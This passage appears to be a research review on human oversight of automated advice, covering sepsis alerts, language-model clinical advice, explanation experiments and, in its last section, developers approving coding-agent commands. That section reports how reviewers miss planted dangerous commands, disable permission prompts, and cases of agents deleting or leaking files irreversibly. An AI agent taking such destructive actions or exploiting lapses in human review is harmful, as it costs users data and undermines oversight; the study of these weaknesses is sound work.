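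It's harder to say whether the responses helped patients. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours earlier than when they dismissed the alert or didn't evaluate it. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but obvious cases are likely to get both quick confirmation and quick antibiotics. Suchi Saria, one of the lead authors, is affiliated with Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company. Mirugwe writes that a "trial" of TREWS showed fewer deaths from sepsis, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies that study as a prospective cohort study, in which researchers follow patients without randomly assigning treatment.

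Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured how machine-learning sepsis alerts affected real patients. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had a sepsis alert system. Sepsis alerts in general therefore seem useful, but the pooled result can't show that opaque ones work better than simple ones.

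Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022 with one that uses boosted trees and that a hospital can tune on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, although more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, and the new one did better at all four. With each version set to flag 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old.

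The alert burden is still heavy. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours, partly because the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes and each high score counts as an alert. A hospital can silence repeats for eight hours after an alert, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found much the same in another group of patients. About one flagged patient in seven had sepsis, but when each score was counted separately, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

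Neither study measured whether staff respond to the new model more often than they did to the old one. At the best of the four health systems, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis matched that of TREWS. If staff there still ignore most alerts, false alarms per patient cannot fully explain the difference between Epic and TREWS, and the design of the alerts or the way the hospital introduced them would be the more likely cause.

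### How trust develops, and when workarounds appear

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of the TREWS hospitals, who had all used the system for at least six months. Most could not explain how it differed from an ordinary rule-based alert. Some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. They used it anyway, and said knowing the logic behind a particular alert would not change their decisions.

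Before clinicians had experience with TREWS, they relied on other people's judgement. Many started using it because a colleague or department head recommended it, or because they had seen how the developers tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own. The hospital had found clinical champions in advance, and it ran the system only in the emergency department for about four months while the developers fixed problems. Staff could question the developers at meetings and ask for changes.

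Later, the clinicians' own experience mattered more. They watched how the system behaved with different kinds of patients and learned when to take it seriously. Response was 22% higher among clinicians who had recently handled an alert, which fits this account, though clinicians who already liked the system would also have used it more.

At clinicians' request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction instead of warning as early as possible, so that the doctor would find something at the bedside to support the alert. This gives the doctor less advance warning but makes her more likely to act. When asked what would persuade them to treat a patient who had no symptoms yet, clinicians mentioned evidence from trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis.

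Experience can also teach people to work around a tool. The breast radiologists had spent years checking marks that rarely helped them, and by the time Lebovitz and colleagues studied them, they were opening the results but, in one radiologist's phrase, "blowing off" most of them. A log of who opened the results would have shown full adoption in all three departments, including the two that made almost no use of the results.

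Busy periods also encourage workarounds. A clinician who takes a TREWS alert seriously has to evaluate the patient and complete paperwork, while dismissing it takes a moment. Henry and colleagues suspect this is why clinicians dismissed correct alerts more often on evening and night shifts. A hospital that makes a response compulsory could therefore raise its response rate without making staff think any harder about the alerts.

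Randomised trials offer some evidence that interruptions are part of the problem. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) covers 54 trials, including 14 of tools that predict or advise. Ten of those 14 had positive results. In the other four, the AI often gave its advice through alerts that interrupted clinicians and required a response. One of these systems found many more missing diagnoses than standard practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts, and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

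### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

Language models can explain their advice in ordinary words, so clinicians might follow it more readily. Two studies tested this with real patients at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and are not physicians, provide most of the care there.

In the first version of the system, clinical officers pressed a button to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, comment on the notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers its use from July to September 2024. Clinicians pressed the button in 47% of 78,366 consultations. Use grew over the three months, but in September it still ranged from about 41% of consultations at one clinic to 81% at another.

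Clinicians often asked for advice without acting on it. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which the clinician had requested the longest form of advice, several paragraphs on diagnosis, tests and treatment. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The reviewers judged that 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines. But clinicians at Penda had told other researchers that they lost confidence when the system suggested something unsuitable, such as a drug they could not get. A few bad suggestions may have led them to give less attention to the many good ones.

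Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The reviewers found that when a clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient, the system's advice led to a full or partial correction only 22% of the time. The system gave harmful advice in 115 consultations, and some or all of that advice ended up in the final notes in 58% of them.

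Some of the gap between 22% and 58% may exist because agreeing is easier than reconsidering, which is a simpler explanation than automation bias. The team re-examined the 37 cases of harmful advice that reviewers had rated as major. In most, the system had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can follow such advice by carrying on as she had planned, whereas she has to change her mind to follow a correction.

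The second version automatically read the notes as the clinician wrote them and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this version, run between April and July 2025 with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, half of whom had the system.

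An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They were more responsive than users of the first version. But red alerts concerned the most serious problems, so the comparison doesn't show that automatic advice works better than advice on request.

The panel judged that clinicians had no good justification for how they responded to 716 of the 1,000 alerts. At most 232 of those responses were refusals, so in at least 484 cases the panel faulted clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Many of them probably followed the easy part and left out something that mattered.

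Clinicians with the system wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan, but their patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the system and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the uncertainty range included a slight increase. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but most of the advice that clinicians set aside was already good.

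Acceptance of AI advice can look much higher when no patient is waiting. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed stored images of the ear and then saw an AI's opinion. When the two disagreed, clinicians switched to the AI's answer 79% of the time. Professors switched less often, 66% of the time. The accepted answers were correct in 96% of cases. When clinicians rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of 104 cases. Acceptance rates on hospital wards are likely to be lower than in this study.

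### How much does legibility explain?

Legibility explains none of the difference between the three radiology departments, because all three tools were equally opaque to their users. It doesn't explain which sepsis system clinicians preferred either. TREWS replaced an alert that fired when a patient met at least two standard signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. Any doctor could follow that rule, yet every clinician Henry and colleagues interviewed preferred TREWS. One called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting doctors to repeat a blood test, even after they had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. In Kenya, several paragraphs of advice in plain English did not change most consultations.

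None of these studies compared a legible tool with an opaque one of the same accuracy, so legibility's effect on use can't be given as a percentage. TREWS also partly explained its alerts by listing the measurements behind each one and starring the most important. The adoption study suggests that this context may have helped, but the interviews found that clinicians had little time to look at such details. On this evidence, legibility accounts for a small part of the variation in use. It probably matters more for a task like assessing bone age, where the user has no other way to check the answer.

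Few false alarms, and few alerts overall, seem to matter more. Clinicians preferred TREWS to its predecessor mainly because it was more reliable, and they responded less after days with many alerts. But accuracy is not enough if the user can't confirm the result in the time available. The chest radiologists could search the scan and thought the search worth their time. The breast radiologists had the images but not enough time to check them, and the bone-age radiologists had only the X-ray they had already read. The delay built into TREWS also gave the doctor something to examine when the alert arrived.

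The evidence for involving peers comes mostly from interviews with 20 clinicians at a hospital where the system had succeeded, although a retail experiment in the next section is also relevant. The evidence for local validation is stronger. To flag 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's new model, the University of Michigan needed to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases than it intended, and its doctors could not have learned this from any single alert, however well the software explained that alert.

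## Does seeing how a tool works help people catch its errors?

Showing overseers how a tool works could help them accept its good advice and reject its bad advice, as many people who want legible tools expect. This would increase both of the good cells in the first section's grid. A convincing account of the tool's reasoning might also lead overseers to accept more of its advice overall, errors included, or they might think they have spotted flaws and reject more of it, including good advice. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to include both right and wrong advice and count the responses to each separately.

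### Overruling a forecast anyone can read

At Tapestry, the fashion company behind Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues ran a field experiment there, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022). According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, allocators got a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales for half of the decisions. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data along with promotions and holidays.

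When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and performed better with it. The two models were about equally good, so the difference in performance came from how the allocators used the advice. When they overruled the legible model, a sales average, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money.

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision-makers. They call the main cause overconfident troubleshooting, which means rejecting a legible tool's advice because one overestimates how well one understands the processes behind it. Suppose the average recommends 40 bags for a store where the allocator expected to send 25. She knows the formula, remembers a busy weekend two weeks ago, and decides that the weekend inflated the figure. She may be right, but she could have explained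 away almost any surprising number like this. With the opaque model, she had no basis for such an explanation because she couldn't see how it reached its number.

The allocators also knew that their peers had helped develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing" and think it worked together with opacity, since allocators who could not question the model relied on the judgement of peers who had helped develop and test it. It is therefore hard to say how much of the result was due to legibility. If those peers had worked on the sales average instead, allocators might have overruled it less. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a vending-machine business in which workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm but more willing once it took their own forecasts into account.

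The Tapestry results show that the overrides did more harm than good, but not whether the allocators caught more of the sales average's real errors. They might have caught more errors while rejecting even more good advice.

People also reject good advice when it is simple to read but its benefit is hard to see. Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 1,011 people managed a virtual kitchen that had lost its chef. An algorithm suggested that the server, a slow cook, should cook twice. The most common suggestion from earlier players was that the server should cook once. Between 83% and 88% of players followed the human tip, compared with 24% to 48% for the algorithm's tip. Yet 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip reached the best possible result in the final round, and fewer than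 1% of the others did. One player rejected the algorithm's tip because the server took 12 time steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef only 8, a correct comparison that left out how the tasks depended on one another.

People can be overconfident even when they can't see how a tool works. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true, with help from a fictitious AI lie detector. Half the statements were lies. Participants learned that the detector was accurate either 54% or 89% of the time, and saw how confident it was about each statement. They sensibly followed the accurate detector more than the inaccurate one. But the more confident a prediction was, the further they moved away from it, especially when it was an accusation of lying. Their changes either made the detector's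 judgements worse or didn't improve them.

People are poor at detecting lies, and Loconte and colleagues attribute part of the result to participants overestimating their own ability. Accusing someone of lying is also socially risky. Some of the effect could come from how people use scales, since anyone who prefers moderate answers will move further from an extreme prediction than from a cautious one. Still, these participants did not become useful overseers when given information about the tool's accuracy and confidence, which many clinicians say they want.

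### A transparent model and its large mistakes

The two Tapestry models differed in several ways besides legibility. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the same predictions and changing only the presentation of the model. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some saw the formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

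In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the prediction, so they understood the model better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's predictions.

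The researchers then tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. Anyone who could see the formula could work this out, but people who saw it stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, found the same pattern. A rough conversion of the reported test statistics puts the difference at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and a third of a standard deviation in the second. These effects are modest, but they are the opposite of what advocates of legibility would predict.

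Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that people reading the formula may have been overloaded, so they paid less attention to the apartment and missed its odd layout. The second is anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it. People who understood the formula correctly guessed that it would give a high price, and this guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, which may have helped them by pulling their own estimates down.

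A fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step, and those who saw the formula still corrected the mistakes less, so anchoring on this guess can't be the whole explanation. The gap essentially disappeared when people saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the overload account, because the message drew attention to what the formula had distracted them from.

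These participants were members of the public judging a few unusual apartments, some of them made up. A nurse who has used NEWS2 for years no longer has to study the chart and may have more attention left for the patient. The eight-feature formula gave the worst results of the four versions in the first two experiments, which also suggests that people do better with less to read.

The formula did help the researchers, who saw from it that the model valued bathrooms too highly and designed the test apartments around that flaw. Caruana's team found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model in much the same way. In both cases, experts had time to study the model and were looking for faults before anyone relied on it. This is good evidence that legibility helps people audit a tool, but the apartment experiments suggest that it may not help people who use the tool case by case.

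### Heat maps and a biased model

Hospitals are more likely to buy an opaque model with an added explanation than a formula they can read. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether such explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes.

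Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw explanations based on the image. Without AI, the clinicians were accurate 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
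| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have helped a little but clearly did not recover the whole loss.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician could have noticed that the highlighted area had nothing to do with pneumonia and discounted the prediction, but only by treating the highlight as evidence about the model. Clinicians can easily treat it instead as a suggestion about where to look on the X-ray.

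Image explanations add little even when the model is not deliberately biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% with an image explanation as well. The second gain could easily be chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the wider literature on these explanations is weak.

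### Explanations in plain language

Language models can put an explanation into sentences, which are easier to follow than a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested how such explanations affect the public and doctors. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Each participant saw its predictions in one of four formats, and the table shows the change in accuracy for each format, in percentage points.

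| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction and confidence only** | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| **Heat map** | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| **Similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| **Language-model explanation** | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a format helped people when the AI was right, the more it hurt them when the AI was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. When the AI was right, the written explanations raised accuracy even if dermatologists had rated them as poor.

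This problem doesn't show up in the average. Over all 12 images, the written explanation produced the largest gain, 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction. If the changes in the table held at other levels of accuracy, the explanation would beat the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A company that tested the formats by average accuracy would therefore choose the one that left its users worst at catching errors. That might be a reasonable choice for a patient with no one else to ask, but it would be a bad one for an overseer whose job is to catch errors.

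In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first answer by 21.5 points, and wrong advice did them almost no harm in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time before seeing the advice. They had few correct answers to lose, so the experiment is a weak test of whether doctors would give up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

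A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task better supports the idea that expertise helps. A larger share of the students were right only when the AI was right. This measure is still imperfect, because someone who ignored the AI but could not recognise the disease would also count as deferring to it.

The physicians gained 17.7 points with the written explanation and 25.8 with the bare prediction, a difference that could be chance. But the written explanation gave them a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanation and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague, although the experiment did not allow this. Among the public, though, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong,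 the explanations often made people more confident in the wrong answer.

### When users can check the explanation

Some studies find benefits from explanations but can't show that explanations help people catch errors. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so participants who believed all of it would have appeared to use the tool perfectly.

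*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step explanations made radiologists more accurate, even though some of the advice was wrong. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and a short history. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

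The radiologists' responses to errors give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' view that the steps helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% of radiologists followed the step-by-step version and 30.6% followed the plain one. Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the steps behind it were wrong (94.0%) than when they were right (90.8%). If they had been checking the steps, the errors should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis.

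Part of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, but this restriction excluded many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

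The list of five diagnoses protected radiologists least from the tool's errors. When the first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists still followed that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. Doctors make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, so a familiar form of reasoning can have a different effect when a machine supplies it.

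A citation gives the user something outside the model to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. They had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then read CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

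CORA's citations helped indicate whether its answers were right. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The next table covers the cases where either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
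| **CORA right: physician switched to its answer** | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer** | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA was right in 121 of 144 disagreements (84%) when its answer came with a supporting source, so it was reasonable to give weight to the source. But physicians who did so gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong. They had checked whether the source agreed with the answer, which is easier than checking whether the answer fits the patient but can miss errors, because a textbook can correctly describe a disease the patient does not have.

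The groups of 23 and 25 are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it, so the citation may not have caused all of the switching.

Across all 219 disagreements in the table, the physicians finished with the right answer 141 times, but they would have been right 171 times if they had always taken CORA's answer. Like the people who adjusted the apartment prices, they lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching errors. Their review may still be worthwhile, as with the overseer in the first section's made-up example, if some of the 31 errors they resisted would have done serious harm.

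### Judging before seeing the advice

Some designs make people form their own view before the machine's answer can influence it. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before learning that there would be a model. They could then revise their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, people who saw the formula were as good at correcting the model's large mistakes as people who did not. Making an estimate had probably led them to look at the apartment's layout, and the screen now showed their own estimate beside the model's prediction.

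In a pilot, participants estimated one apartment, saw the model's prediction for it, and moved on to the next. Those who could see the two-feature formula soon began to make first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned the formula and were applying it themselves. A simple legible tool can therefore make its overseer less independent, because after enough cases her own judgement may repeat the tool's mistakes. This could be a problem for a nurse who has added up the same score thousands of times, although nobody in these experiments used a tool for that long.

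Xu and colleagues compared the two orders directly by having some participants judge each photograph before seeing the AI's advice and showing others the advice from the start. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. But the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group, perhaps because people who deferred more gained as much from the AI's correct answers as they lost from its mistakes.

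Forming a view first can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Once a doctor has settled on a diagnosis, she may resist both right and wrong advice. Whether she should see the tool's suggestion first therefore depends on whether she is there to catch its rare errors or to benefit from its knowledge.

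Making an independent judgement first also takes time. The experts who had about 15 seconds to check each AI-graded answer could not have graded every answer themselves first. An organisation could ask for independent judgements on a random sample of cases. This would measure how often the tool and the overseer disagree, but it would miss errors in the other cases.

Even when people have time to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's, doing so protects them only partially. The physicians who used CORA all wrote down their own answers first, and most still gave up a correct one when a source seemed to support CORA's mistake. The radiologists in the previous section also judged each scan first, but one group's tool was worth using because they could go back to the scan and look for the nodule.

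A warning about unusual cases takes less effort from the user. The red message in the apartment experiment moved people's estimates away from the model's inflated prices, whether or not they could see the formula. The researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, but a hospital would need a second program to find patients unlike those the model had learned from. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training one. If it flagged too many ordinary patients, clinicians would start to dismiss its warnings, as they do other alerts.

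## Do the clinical findings hold for people supervising AI agents?

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that carries out software tasks largely by itself. It edits files, runs commands on the developer's computer and uses the results to choose its next step. Before an action that might do damage, many agents show the developer the command and wait for approval or rejection. The developer is then in much the same position as a doctor who gets a drug alert. Both can get back to work most quickly by clicking through, the doctor by dismissing the warning and the developer by approving the command.

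The clinical record suggests four predictions about these developers:

1. They will approve frequent, mostly harmless requests by habit, as prescribers override alerts that are nearly always false.
2. They will catch fewer dangerous requests as a session goes on. The clinical support for this is weak, because Ancker and colleagues found better evidence for overload than for numbness from repetition.
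3. Some of them will switch the check off or work around it.
4. They will look harder at requests that are few and important, which is what hospitals hope for when they prune their alerts.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Like a high override rate, this doesn't prove carelessness. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, but at 100 requests a day she also approves a dangerous one about every ten working days.

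To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the two checks overlapped:

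| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. These testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the ones it let through (6 of 116). If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

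The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. But they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose own database is at risk might catch much more than 13.6%. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the test.

Still, developers describe similar habits in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types included reading passwords and running destructive commands. People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do this (61%, compared with 67% of the others). Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions,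 because a deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more such approvals than the rest for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but the pattern resembles the Alabama allergy data, in which prescribers overrode alerts for life-threatening reactions about as often as other alerts.

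### Attention within a session and over months

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This test measured fatigue more directly than anything in the clinical studies, because the experimenters knew which request was dangerous and how many had come before it.

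However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show each tester the command. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

Even if the whole decline is real, fatigue explains only a small part of the problem. Testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands when they were fresh. Shorter sessions or more breaks might bring a tired reviewer back to catching 17%, which is still very poor for a safeguard.

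*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how attention changed as 36 participants each used an agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the basic checks but had a hidden flaw. Participants fixed the flaw in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

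Participants were more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed the hidden flaw in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task straight after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. The result fits probability matching from the research on alerts, since people seemed to adjust how carefully they checked to how the agent had just performed.

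Reviewers also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. They approved 27.9% of the submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so the growing leniency was specific to agents' code.

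Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. The agents all received updates during those months, and if their code improved, a sensible reviewer would approve more of it and find less to comment on. Override rates in hospitals have the same weakness when used to measure fatigue.

### Switching the check off

The third prediction holds most clearly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

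Some of these users later regretted it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files or had flaws that could let this happen. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the request; some reports fall into both groups. Of the cases with actual or demonstrated harm and a known outcome, 40% led to a loss that nobody could fully reverse.

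In the reported incidents, the human check was often missing when it was needed. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 of the incidents, more than failures of human review did. The reports can't show how often turning off the prompts leads to harm, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

A developer who turns off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have watched the work as a whole and stepped in when it looked wrong, much as an experienced nurse might silence a monitor but keep watching the patient. This kind of supervision works when a problem unfolds slowly enough to stop, but not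 when a command deletes a directory in a second.

### Do fewer and weightier reviews get more scrutiny?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people do read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval as one way to reduce fatigue.

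But developers may reject a safe plan, for example because they want a simpler design. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The 39% is therefore good evidence that developers pay attention to plans, but weak evidence that they catch dangerous ones. Nobody has yet planted dangerous steps in plans and counted how many people find them.

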